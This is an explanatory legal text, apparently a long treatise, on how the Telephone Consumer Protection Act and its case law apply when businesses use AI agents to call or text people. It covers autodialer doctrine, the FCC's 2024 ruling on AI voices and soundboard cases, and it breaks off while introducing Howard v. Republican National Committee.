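# Robocall Law and Liability for Contact Made by AI Agents

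## The law of automated calls and the parties behind an AI agent's call

Robocall law is the United States law governing automated telephone calls and text messages. Its main statute is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Except in emergencies, the Act forbids calling a mobile phone with certain dialing equipment, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, writes rules under the Act. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for a fixed sum per call. In three decades of these lawsuits, judges have often had to decide what counts as automation, what counts as permission, and which of several companies made a call. Their decisions now matter for AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions towards a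 goal, because businesses have begun using these agents to call and text people who never asked to be contacted.

### The companies behind one call

Suppose a roofing company's sales manager gives an AI agent a list of mobile numbers and tells it to call each one and sell a roof inspection. A woman who has never dealt with the company picks up. The agent greets her in a fluent voice, answers her questions and offers her an appointment on Tuesday morning.

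The sales manager is the user, who gives the agent its task, and the roofing company is the deployer, which runs the agent. The user and the deployer often belong to different firms. For example, a software company may run the agent as a service that the roofer subscribes to, in which case the software company is the deployer and the roofer is its customer.

The agent needs a calling platform to reach a phone. The platform is a company whose software lets customers place calls or send messages. The agent sends it the number to ring, the number to display on the recipient's screen, and the instructions for the conversation, and the platform starts the call over the internet. Once somebody answers, the platform runs a loop in which one program turns the recipient's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, a speech model turns the reply into sound, and the platform plays the sound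 to the recipient. Some models take in and produce audio directly, so they don't need the two conversions. The platform also keeps the call logs and can limit how many calls a customer runs at once.

The model provider supplies the language or voice model that the platform uses. Its computers receive the transcript or audio, together with the deployer's instructions, and return the next words. They usually have no connection to the telephone network, and the provider might learn only from the content of the instructions that the words are going to a stranger's phone. If the deployer has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines, the provider receives no data from the call.

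Voice service providers, or phone companies, carry the call. The originating provider accepts it from the platform and puts it on the network, other carriers may pass it along, and the terminating provider rings the woman's phone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), the originating provider also signs the call digitally to vouch for the caller's number, and the terminating provider checks that signature when it decides whether to deliver, label or block the call. The signature covers only routing data, so neither company can learn from it what the call is for or whether an AI voice will speak once the call connects.

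The information a court would want is therefore scattered. The roofing company knows what it is selling and whether the woman gave permission. The platform can see how many numbers the agent calls and how quickly people hang up. The model provider may see the words of the call, and the phone companies see numbers and routes. One firm can also have more than one of these roles. For example, a calling platform that connects its own numbers to the network may be a voice service provider.

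### Why Congress acted in 1991

Congress gave its reasons for the 1991 Act in findings that now appear in the notes to 47 U.S.C. § 227, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. It found that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans every day, and that telemarketing sales had reached $435 billion in 1990, more than four times the 1984 figure. Over half the states already restricted telemarketing, but telemarketers could evade a state's law by calling from another state, so Congress concluded that only federal law would reach them.

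In its findings, Congress recorded that residents considered automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". It rejected relying on call-avoiding technology because such technology was costly, was not available everywhere and put the burden on the person receiving the calls. It concluded that a ban with exceptions for consent and emergencies was the only effective way to protect people. Congress also wanted to leave room for legitimate telemarketing, so lawyers for companies and for consumers can both find support in the findings.

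Despite the ban, Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) also reports 48.7 billion calls over the preceding twelve months, the lowest such total since November 2022. The yearly count had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. All of these figures come from a single index compiled by YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, and they include lawful calls, such as school closures and prescription reminders, as well as fraudulent ones. Automated texts have grown much faster, from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

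### What § 227 prohibits

Section 227(b) makes it unlawful for "any person" to call a mobile number using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior express consent, unless the call is for emergency purposes. An autodialer is, roughly, equipment that can generate random or sequential numbers and dial them. The rule also covers calls to emergency lines and hospital rooms, and it applies to callers abroad when the recipient is in the United States. For residential landlines, it restricts only calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the FCC may exempt non-commercial calls and some commercial ones. For sales calls, FCC rules require written consent.

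Section 227(b) covers a call to a mobile phone if the call uses either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Congressional Research Service describes robocalls more narrowly, as calls that have both elements. The roofing company's agent can therefore bring the company within § 227(b) by using an artificial voice, even if it calls numbers one by one from a fixed list, with no random dialing.

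Section 227(c) covers unwanted sales calls, whether a person or a machine does the talking. Congress told the FCC to write rules for residential subscribers who object to telephone solicitations and allowed it to set up a national list of their numbers, which opened in 2003 as the National Do Not Call Registry. A company that calls a listed number to sell something breaks the rules, even if a salesperson dials by hand, unless it has the subscriber's permission or an established business relationship. Calls from tax-exempt nonprofits do not count as telephone solicitations. Complying with § 227(c) does not excuse a violation of § 227(b), so the roofing company must satisfy both.

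The two subsections also identify the responsible party in different words. Section 227(b) applies to a person who "makes" or "initiates" a call and defines neither verb. The right to sue under § 227(c) covers calls "by or on behalf of the same entity", which plainly includes calls that a business has someone else make. Under both, the defendant must be a person or a company, not software, so a court that finds the AI agent chose the number must still decide which person or company is responsible.

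Section 227 also directs the FCC, in subsection (d), to require artificial-voice messages to identify the business behind them at the start. Subsection (e) forbids sending false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. Section 227 does not use the term "artificial intelligence," but two House bills pending in May 2026 would add it. One would require callers to disclose that an AI is imitating a human, and the other would extend the technical standards for artificial-voice systems to AI-generated messages.

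### Who can enforce it

Private plaintiffs do much of the enforcing. A recipient can sue over a single call under § 227(b) for $500 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, and a judge may triple the award if the violation was willful or knowing. Under § 227(c), the plaintiff needs more than one call from the same entity within twelve months, and the defendant has a defense if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. Violations accumulate quickly with automated calls, as they do with junk faxes. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), traced the large volume of junk-fax litigation to that speed, the fixed minimum per violation, and the class action.

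The FCC writes the rules, grants exemptions, issues rulings interpreting the statute and imposes fines, but it has to refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice for collection. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, that the department actively pursued two, and that in 2023 the government collected none of the penalties it had imposed that year. Many of the offenders are hard to find or have no money. An established business with assets faces a greater risk from a class action than from the FCC.

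The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, works alongside the FCC. It enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which rests on a different statute, and runs the Do Not Call Registry. State attorneys general can sue in federal court under § 227 when they see a pattern of unlawful calls to their residents. They must notify the FCC, which may join the case, and they cannot bring a new suit against a defendant the FCC is already suing over the same violations. Congress also lets states restrict calls within their borders more tightly than federal law does, so a caller has to check state law too.

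### How far FCC rulings bind the courts

Congress left many terms in § 227 undefined, and for three decades the FCC interpreted them through orders and declaratory rulings. Until recently, those interpretations usually decided cases.

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 decision, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now use their own judgment on what a statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If Congress has given an agency discretion, the court must determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Older decisions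 that upheld agency action under *Chevron* remain good law.

*Loper Bright* did not by itself free trial judges from FCC orders, because the Hobbs Act of 1950 gives the federal courts of appeals "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of those orders, on a petition filed within sixty days. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke lists seven circuits that read the Act to require federal trial courts (district courts) to follow an FCC order even if they thought it misread the law it interpreted.

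*McLaughlin* arose from one such order. McKesson, a healthcare company, had sent unsolicited fax advertisements to medical practices through a subsidiary in 2009 and 2010. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates sued in 2014, and the district court certified a class that included people who had received the faxes through online services. In 2019, at the request of a company outside the lawsuit, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the Act. The district court considered itself bound by that ruling, so it threw out the online claims and dissolved the class. McLaughlin was left with $6,000 in damages for twelve faxes.

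The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three on June 20, 2025. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that when Congress wants to stop courts from re-examining an agency's reading in an enforcement case, it says so in the statute, as it did in the Clean Water Act. The Hobbs Act has no such clause. A court "determines the validity" of an order when it issues a declaratory judgment for or against the order, and a trial judge deciding whether a defendant broke the TCPA issues no such judgment. District courts must therefore interpret the TCPA for themselves, "affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation", in both private and government suits. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the text of the Hobbs Act clearly barred such late challenges and feared that companies would skip the sixty-day petition and wait to be sued. The majority replied that many defendants could not have known of an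 order in time, or did not yet exist when the agency issued it. Much of the AI calling business is in that position. A company founded in 2025, for example, could not have petitioned against the FCC's February 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

The decision left the fax question itself open, and the Ninth Circuit, in *True Health Chiropractic, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), sent the case back to the district court that August. A party that challenged an order in a court of appeals and lost may still be unable to argue the point again, and a district court may still have to follow its own circuit's decision upholding the order. Some FCC rules are also less open to challenge than others. Congress expressly authorized the agency to grant exemptions under § 227(b) and to design the do-not-call rules under § 227(c), and *Loper Bright* allows for discretion that Congress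 has granted. A ruling on what "artificial or prerecorded voice" means has less protection because it interprets the statute, which is now a job for judges.

An FCC ruling no longer settles a legal question, and either side may challenge it. *The Supreme Court Reins in Agency Power Again*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists among the rulings open to challenge the one on AI voices, which helps plaintiffs, and a 2020 ruling that certain texting platforms are not autodialers, which helps the businesses that use them. Federal courts soon disagreed about whether the do-not-call provisions cover text messages. On July 21, 2025, a judge in Illinois held that they do not and a court in Oregon held that they do, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages Not Subject to TCPA's DNC Requirements* (2025). A company that calls or texts nationwide therefore cannot rely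 on the reading that favors it.

### The order of the questions

A lawyer assessing the roofing company's call first checks whether the dialing system is an autodialer and, if not, whether the agent's voice is artificial. Even if neither is true, the do-not-call rules, the rules on texts or a state's own law may apply. The next question is consent, which can end the case if the woman gave it and has not withdrawn it. If she never consented, somebody has broken the law, and the lawyer must determine who made the call and whether another business is liable for it under the law of agency. The lawyer can then consider whether a claim can be brought against the calling platform or the model provider, which supplied the tools. The plaintiff may have to trace the call through the phone network to find any of these companies, and the case's value depends on the number of calls and on which defendant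 can pay.

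## Decide whether the dialing system is an autodialer

The roofing company's lawyer first checks whether the equipment that placed the call is an autodialer. This matters most for texts, which courts treat as calls under § 227(b). Unlike an agent that speaks, a texting agent has no artificial voice, so a plaintiff suing over its messages under § 227(b) has to prove that an autodialer sent them. If she can't, that claim fails even if she never agreed to the messages. She may still have a claim under the do-not-call rules or a state law that defines automated dialing more broadly.

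### The words of the definition

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act defines an "automatic telephone dialing system" in one sentence of § 227(a), and courts have disagreed about much of that sentence's wording.

- "equipment which has the capacity": Lawyers dispute whether a device counts if it could generate numbers but did not do so for the call in question, or if it could do so only after somebody changed its software.
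- "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called": A device that stores a customer list plainly stores telephone numbers. The dispute is whether storing them is enough.
- "using a random or sequential number generator": A random generator puts out numbers in no predictable order, and a sequential one counts upward. Courts have had to decide whether the generator must create telephone numbers or whether any number will do, such as a customer's place in a queue.
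- "and to dial such numbers": The equipment must also place the call. A language model with no connection to a phone line therefore cannot be an autodialer by itself.

In 1991 a telemarketer could use an autodialer to call a block of ten thousand numbers without knowing who owned any of them. The machine would reach hospitals, fire stations and people with unlisted numbers. It could also tie up all of a business's lines at once, because businesses often held consecutive numbers.

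### The FCC's wider readings

By 2003 many call centers used predictive dialers to call lists of existing numbers. A predictive dialer calls several people at once and uses the length of recent calls and the share of people who answer to estimate when a salesperson will next be free. The FCC ruled that year that predictive dialers were autodialers, even though their numbers came from a database, because it considered dialing without human intervention to be the basic function of an autodialer.

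Under this human intervention test, courts looked at how much of the dialing a person did. The National Law Review's *No Robots, No Mercy* (2026) describes *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), in which a federal judge in New Jersey held that a calling system was not an autodialer because a worker, known as a clicker agent, had to launch each call by hand. The Second Circuit was stricter in *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), where a person had uploaded a list, written a message and clicked "send". It held that clicking "send" was not the same as dialing. Plaintiffs could easily have met this test against an AI agent that works through a list overnight, because no person takes part in the dialing.

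In 2015 the FCC widened the definition again by interpreting "capacity" to include both what a device could already do and "potential functionalities" that somebody could add by changing the software. Commissioner Ajit Pai dissented, objecting that the order "dramatically expands the TCPA's reach" and would mainly benefit trial lawyers. According to *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, smartphones and cloud-based apps had made the 1991 definition especially hard to apply.

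In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that almost any smartphone could become an autodialer if its owner downloaded an app. On the FCC's reading, the owner would risk at least $500 for every unwanted call to a mobile phone, even if they never downloaded the app. Congress had aimed the Act at some hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, and the FCC's reading would have extended it to hundreds of millions of ordinary callers. The court set aside that part of the order. It also suggested judging capacity by how much it would take to make the device work as an autodialer, and whether that was "the simple flipping of a switch" or something closer to rebuilding it from top to bottom.

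Judge Lynch (2018), in *King v. Time Warner Cable Inc*, turned that suggestion into a rule for the Second Circuit. Time Warner's system checked billing records for customers more than 30 days late and dialed the number on each account. One of those numbers belonged to Araceli King, who was not the customer the company was trying to reach. The system called her 163 times between July 2013 and August 2014, and she asked the company to stop after the first ten calls. The trial judge relied on the FCC's broad view of capacity and awarded her triple damages of $1,500 for each of the other 153 calls, or $229,500 in total.

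The Second Circuit threw out that judgment and sent the case back. Lynch held that a device is an autodialer if it currently has the features of one, "whether or not those features are actually in use" for the call, but not if it would need additional features to qualify. The Third Circuit had reached essentially the same conclusion three days earlier in *Dominguez v. Yahoo*.

### The split over stored lists and *Facebook v. Duguid*

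In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), a case about a gym's promotional texts, the Ninth Circuit then widened the definition in another way. It read "using a random or sequential number generator" as modifying only "produce", so equipment that stored a list and dialed it automatically was an autodialer even if it generated no numbers. The Second and Sixth Circuits later agreed, but the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits required a number generator. A business that used one texting program nationwide could therefore owe $500 per message in California and nothing in Illinois.

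The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) ended that split in favor of the circuits with the narrower reading. Facebook lets users request a text when someone tries to log in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid kept getting these texts and could not stop them, although he had never had a Facebook account. Justice Sotomayor suggested that the previous holder of his number might have signed up, Courthouse News reported. Duguid brought a proposed class action, arguing that Facebook stored numbers in a database and programmed its equipment to text them automatically. Facebook replied that its system used no random or sequential number generator.

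The case depended on whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" modifies both "store" and "produce" or only "produce". Justice Sotomayor, writing for eight justices, held that it modifies both. A modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series. A rule against "buying or selling shares, using inside information", for example, does not forbid every purchase. The two verbs also share one object, "telephone numbers to be called", so it would be odd to apply the modifier to only one of them. The comma before "using" supports the same reading. Duguid argued that a modifier should attach only to what comes immediately before it, but the words immediately before the comma are "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce". Justice Alito agreed only with the result.

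The Court also reasoned that Duguid's reading would have covered any equipment that stores and dials numbers, including virtually every modern cell phone, while Congress was worried about machines that dialed emergency lines at random or tied up a company's consecutively numbered lines. Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", so the narrow reading would soon leave the Act with little to regulate. Sotomayor replied that the Court could not rewrite the statute to update it. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* also describes the equipment that the definition still covers as obsolescent.

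*Duguid* also left little room for the human intervention test. Duguid had proposed the test to keep ordinary phones out of his broad definition, because a person has to dial them. Sotomayor answered in a footnote that every device needs some human intervention at some stage, and she declined to decide how much automation is too much. This was the more important part of the decision for AI agents, because how independently an agent runs no longer makes its dialing system an autodialer.

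### Footnote 7 and the customer list

If the phrase about the generator applies to "store", it must be possible to store telephone numbers with a number generator. Duguid said it was not, because any device that did so would already be "producing" numbers. In footnote 7, the Court gave an example of how storing and producing might differ. An autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order "in which to pick phone numbers from a preproduced list", and then store those numbers to dial later.

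Plaintiffs relied on the example because almost any marketing platform puts its list in some order. David Borden looked for life insurance quotes on Progressive's website and then began receiving texts from eFinancial, an insurance seller. He alleged that eFinancial's software gave each lead a sequential ID number and used a sequential generator to decide whom to text next, based on the days since each person had filled in the form. Judge Lee, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), rejected the claim. He reasoned that the autodialer definition uses the word "number" three times, that the first use expressly means telephone numbers, and that the last must too because only telephone numbers can be dialed. Giving the middle use a different meaning would make the sentence confusing.

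Lee also traced the Court's example in footnote 7 to a trade association's brief, where the list consisted of telephone numbers that a machine had randomly or sequentially generated. Borden, by contrast, had provided the number that was contacted. This is a better answer than calling the footnote a stray remark, because it explains how a device could store generated numbers without the autodialer definition covering every customer database.

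In *Beal v. Truman Road Development* (2022), which courts also cite as *Beal v. Outfield Brew House*, the Eighth Circuit considered a system that picked customers at random from a database and sent them promotional texts. The court held that the system was not an autodialer, because selecting phone numbers from a database is not producing them.

In the Second Circuit, Judge Chin (2024) took the same approach in *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd*. Marina Soliman had signed up for Subway offers by text. She later replied "STOP" to one, and Subway confirmed that it had unsubscribed her, but four days later it sent her another offer. The court affirmed the dismissal of her suit because Subway's system worked from a list, so texting her after she opted out did not violate the autodialer provision. Chin gave the FCC's 2003 ruling on predictive dialers little weight because the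 agency's orders had never settled whether a device must generate numbers itself. *McLaughlin* has since made it easier for trial judges to do the same.

Judge Nardacci (2024) dissented on this point and made the fullest case for the wider reading. She argued that the majority had inserted the word "telephone" before "number generator". To programmers, a random number generator can output anything from single digits to ZIP codes, as Judge VanDyke of the Ninth Circuit had written in an earlier concurrence. If the generator has to create telephone numbers, the word "store" adds nothing, because "produce" already covers any device that creates them. She also thought the majority's reading left no use for the consent exception, because a company can have consent from people on a list but is unlikely to have it from people whose numbers a machine has just generated.

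The argument about "store" exposes a weakness in the majority's reading, and the Court acknowledged in *Duguid* that Congress might have used two words where one would do. The consent argument is less persuasive if *King* is right about capacity. A company might own equipment that can generate numbers but use it only to call its own customers. Under *King*, those calls still involve an autodialer, so the company still needs consent and the consent exception is not superfluous.

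A few trial judges have sided with the plaintiffs. Chin cites *Scherrer v. FPT Operating Co.* (Colorado, 2023) and *Libby v. National Republican Senatorial Committee* (Texas, 2021), which both accepted that a system could qualify if it used a number generator to order or select numbers from a stored list. But appellate decisions in the Second, Third, Eighth and Ninth Circuits favor a business that texts from a customer list.

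### "Sent with AI" as proof of an autodialer

Plaintiffs rarely know what software a company used, so they infer it from the messages. Anthony Trupia, who represented himself, had contacted an Oklahoma car dealer in June 2024 to arrange service. In December and again in March, he received a text from "Amber" that addressed him by name and offered to schedule his next visit. An employee told him that Amber was an AI virtual assistant. He sued, arguing that the use of AI and the texts' generic wording showed that the dealer had used an autodialer.

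In *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises LLC* (2025), the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Trupia could not try again with a better complaint. The judge held that neither the text's generic wording nor Amber's identity as an AI assistant could establish the use of an autodialer. According to the complaint, Trupia had given the dealer his number and the text mentioned the dealer's records, so nobody had generated the number. The ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning applies to most businesses that use an AI assistant to follow up with customers, because the question depends on where the number came from and not on the software that wrote the message.

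Courts have been less consistent about whether a high volume of messages suggests an autodialer. The *TCPA Tracker* (2025), a newsletter on these cases, reports a Sixth Circuit decision that a large number of calls alone does not plausibly show an autodialer. But in June 2026 a federal judge in California let a similar claim go forward in *Cupp v. TA Fintech*. The plaintiff alleged receiving 105 unwanted, similarly worded messages about "AI" trading signals, at about 7:55 a.m., 11:55 a.m. and 5:55 p.m. each day. The texts advertised an AI product, and the ruling did not depend on whether AI had sent them.

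*Cupp* is hard to reconcile with *Borden*, which binds judges in California. A fixed schedule and a template show automation, but they are as consistent with a stored list of numbers as with numbers the system generated. The judge did not reject *Borden*'s rule, but thought it too early to dismiss the case when the company held the details of its equipment. According to *Bad Facts Bad Law* (2026), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend these suits, the company will probably still win, but only after spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on its defense. An AI agent that texts each person repeatedly on a timetable could put its deployer in the same position.

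### An agent working from a list

The roofing company's sales manager gave the agent a list of mobile numbers. If those numbers came from past customers, a web form, or public records about homeowners, the dialing system is not an autodialer under any of the appellate decisions since *Duguid*. The agent can reorder the list, skip people who seem unlikely to buy, or call back at a better hour without making the system an autodialer.

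The result is the same if the agent finds the numbers itself. Suppose the manager asks it to find homeowners with old roofs, and it searches property records, matches names to phone numbers and contacts the two hundred best prospects. A number generator produces numbers without regard to who holds them, which is why the machines of 1991 rang fire stations. The agent starts with a person who might want a roof and then looks up the number. Its choices may be hard to predict, but they are not random in the relevant sense, because each one depends on facts about the recipient. The agent could still annoy many people, and Congress wrote the Act partly to prevent that, but the autodialer definition does not cover every kind of unwanted contact.

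A plaintiff might reply that language models use random numbers. At each step a model usually assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software uses a random number generator to pick one. If the agent's output decides who gets the next text, a generator has helped order the list. That might be enough under Nardacci's reading of footnote 7, but it is not enough under the reading in *Borden* and *Soliman*, because the generator produced words, or at most a calling order, while the telephone numbers came from somewhere else.

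The source of the list still needs checking. If the company bought its list from a broker who built it by counting through a block of numbers, it resembles the list in the trade association's brief that Lee distinguished from Borden's. Language models also sometimes make up phone numbers. An agent that fills a gap in its records with a plausible ten-digit number and dials it comes closer to using a random number generator to produce telephone numbers than a customer database does. One such call is probably a stray error and not the basis of a class action. A deployer can prevent such calls by having the calling platform refuse any number that is not in the source records.

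### An agent that can write code

Many agents can write and run programs. An agent connected to a calling platform could generate random phone numbers with a few lines of code and dial them. Since the definition covers equipment that "has the capacity" to do this, a plaintiff can argue that such an agent is an autodialer even when it works from a customer list.

*King* is the best support for this argument. Under that decision, the agent need not have generated a number for the call in question, provided it has the features to do so now. By the D.C. Circuit's measure, little is needed to make the agent autodial. The manager types a sentence, without installing software or hiring a programmer, which looks more like flipping a switch than rebuilding a machine. Lynch's analogy also helps the plaintiff. He wrote that an employer looking for somebody with the capacity to do engineering work would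 not consider people who have yet to earn a degree, but might consider a qualified engineer who needs some instruction. An agent that can already write the program is more like the qualified engineer.

The rule Lynch drew from this works against the plaintiff, though. He excluded devices that can autodial "only if additional features are added", and cited with approval an earlier decision that a system is not an autodialer if it needs reprogramming or new software. The number-generating program does not exist until the agent writes it, so the agent's ability to write it is an ability to add a feature. That is close to what the FCC called potential functionality in 2015, which the D.C. Circuit rejected.

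The smartphone problem is also worse here, because anyone can now ask an AI assistant on a phone or laptop to write a program that generates numbers. If that ability made the equipment an autodialer, nearly every phone would qualify, and its owner would risk owing $500 for an unwanted call to a friend's mobile. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both rejected readings of the definition because they led to that result. A judge would need a principled way to distinguish the roofing company's agent from an ordinary phone with an assistant on it. The most likely distinction is the agent's live connection to a calling platform, but it is a weak one, since a phone can place calls too.

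The Act forbids making a call "using" an autodialer, and in *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions* (2022) the Third Circuit found no violation because the lender had called people from its own borrower lists without relying on random or sequential generation. The system's unused capacity for such generation was not enough. *Panzarella* is in tension with *King* on this point, and the Supreme Court did not resolve the tension in *Duguid*, which was about the grammar of the autodialer definition.

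The capacity argument is therefore weak for calls to a real customer list. It is strongest in the Second Circuit, where *King* remains the leading decision, but even there the plaintiff must argue that the agent already has a feature that would require a program nobody has written. The argument may be most useful for surviving a motion to dismiss, under the reasoning in *Cupp* that only the defendant knows how the equipment works.

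The argument is much stronger if the program already exists. If the deployer has given the agent a tool for generating numbers, or an earlier task left such a script in its workspace, the agent has the feature now, and under *King* it does not matter that nobody used it for the plaintiff's call. A calling platform that offers customers a number-range dialer creates the same risk for customers who never switch it on. Deployers can reduce the risk by withholding code tools from agents that place calls. They should also keep a record of where each number came from, which is the best answer to both this argument and the inference in *Cupp*.

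None of these refinements helps if a user tells the agent to try every number in an area code and it does so. The agent and the calling platform have together generated telephone numbers in sequence and dialed them, which is what Congress described in 1991. The user only had to type the instruction and didn't need to buy special equipment, so this old form of telemarketing may become easier to bring back than the phrase "senescent technology" suggests.

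## Decide whether the agent speaks with an artificial voice

An agent working from a customer list is unlikely to be using an autodialer, but the roofing company still needs the woman's consent if the agent's voice is artificial or prerecorded. Most § 227(b) claims over AI phone calls will therefore depend on what kind of voice the agent uses.

### The voice is enough by itself

The word "or" in § 227(b)(1)(A) means that an artificial or prerecorded voice is enough on a call to a mobile phone, even without an autodialer. The provision covers calls "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". The wording for residential lines supports that reading. It covers calls "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" (quoted in *What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026), which would make little sense if a voice counted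 only on an autodialed call. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court noted that its narrow definition of an autodialer did not affect the ban on artificial and prerecorded voices.

Under the Congressional Research Service's narrower definition, a hand-dialed call in a cloned voice would not be a robocall. The same call to a mobile phone would still violate § 227(b) without consent. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the agency's September meeting, follows the statute more closely. Its definition covers any call or text sent with an autodialer and any call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice. A compliance officer who relied on the Congressional Research Service's definition could wrongly conclude that an AI agent needs no consent if an employee dials the number.

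### The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices

The Act does not define "artificial", and Congress wrote it decades before software could hold a telephone conversation. Some callers therefore hoped that an AI able to listen and reply would have the same freedom as a live human caller. LexBlog (2024) describes this theory and reports that the FCC has rejected it.

On February 8, 2024, the FCC confirmed that "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes "current AI technologies that generate human voices". It did this in a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law instead of adding a new rule, and announced that the vote was unanimous. The ruling came weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

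The FCC reasoned that AI-generated voices are artificial because "a person is not speaking them", according to JD Supra. This holds whether the software clones a real person's voice or invents one. If the software incorporates recordings of a real person, the voice can also count as prerecorded. A voice is still artificial when talking to the AI feels close to talking to a person, because the FCC asks whether a real person is speaking in real time.

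Under the ruling, businesses may still use AI voices if they have the recipient's consent or an exemption applies. Inside Global Tech (2024) adds that a call remains covered when a live agent controls the artificial voice to make it seem that the agent is speaking.

Since *McLaughlin*, a trial judge can give the ruling respect but need not follow it, so the roofing company could argue that its agent's voice is not artificial. The statute's wording makes that argument difficult. Congress banned "artificial or prerecorded" voices. A voice model that composes each sentence after hearing the recipient is not playing a recording, and if "artificial" did not cover its speech either, the word would add very little to "prerecorded". Speech synthesizers already existed in 1991, so "artificial" had an obvious meaning when Congress passed the statute.

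The company could rely instead on the Act's purpose. The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1991 complained that automated calls could interact with people only in preprogrammed ways and did not let the caller feel the other person's frustration. A modern agent can answer an unexpected question, apologize and hang up when asked, so much of the first complaint no longer applies. But Congress regulated artificial voices without an exception for those that converse well. An agent can also make hundreds of calls at once without the company paying a salesperson for each one, a cost that used to limit how many strangers a company could bother.

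A court would probably reach the FCC's result without deferring to it. The ruling is worded a little more cautiously. It refers to "current AI technologies that resemble human voices", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), and according to LexBlog, the word "current" lets the agency change its position on later systems. Better technology probably wouldn't change the answer, though, because a more convincing imitation of a person still isn't a person speaking.

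### Soundboards and voices that a person steers

Regulators and courts have faced a similar argument over soundboards, software that lets a call center operator play recorded clips by pressing buttons. The operator listens to the recipient and chooses a greeting, an answer or even a laugh, so the recipient may think the recorded person is on the line.

In 2009, Federal Trade Commission staff advised one company that the Telemarketing Sales Rule's restrictions on prerecorded messages did not apply to its soundboard calls, because a live operator controlled the conversation. They withdrew that advice in 2016. By then they had evidence that some operators were handling more than one call at a time and that people were not getting sensible answers to their questions.

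In *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), a federal court in the Western District of Oklahoma considered whether soundboard calls use a prerecorded voice under the TCPA. NorthStar, which sold home security systems, had hired a call center, Yodel Technologies, whose operators used a soundboard to find interested homeowners. Robert Braver received one of the calls and sued for himself and others. The defendants argued that a person had directed every call, so the conversation was interactive and unlike the recorded messages Congress had in mind. The court ruled that the operators had used a prerecorded voice to deliver a message, and that the Act has no exception for calls on which a person selects the recordings. In 2020, the FCC's consumer bureau took the same view when it rejected NorthStar's request to exempt soundboard calls.

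*Braver* is a trial court decision and binds no other judge, but it is a useful comparison for AI agents. Having a human operator choose the soundboard clips did not help the caller there, so having a language model choose them is unlikely to help either. If the agent generates speech instead, its voice is artificial rather than prerecorded, and the caller still needs consent.

The FCC assumed in its proposed rules, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), that the Act can also cover calls in which a person types each sentence and a speech program reads it aloud. It proposed to exempt artificial-voice calls that people with speech or hearing disabilities make with the help of technology, if the calls contain no advertising. The exemption would be unnecessary if choosing the words were enough to make a voice live.

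A call in which a salesperson reads aloud whatever an AI writes involves no artificial voice, even if the salesperson adds nothing. A company could therefore have a language model write its side of every sales call and avoid this part of § 227(b) by paying people to speak the lines.

Real-time voice conversion, in which software changes a speaker's voice as they talk to soften an accent or imitate somebody else, is harder to classify. The FCC's reasoning helps the caller because a person is speaking the words. But the recipient hears a voice that software has produced, and the ruling's remark about a live agent who controls an artificial voice helps the plaintiff. A better test than whether a machine made the sound may be whether the recipient hears the speaker's own voice, because mobile networks also compress speech and reconstruct it at the other end. Under that test, imitating a celebrity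 would count as artificial, removing background noise would not, and softening an accent would be a close case.

### *Howard* and voices the recipient chooses to hear

The Ninth Circuit considered a different limit in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided January 13, 2026. During the 2020 election, the committee sent Howard a text with a video file attached. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026), the file downloaded automatically, but Howard had to press play to hear the recorded voice. He said he had never signed up for the committee's messages, and sued on behalf of a class.

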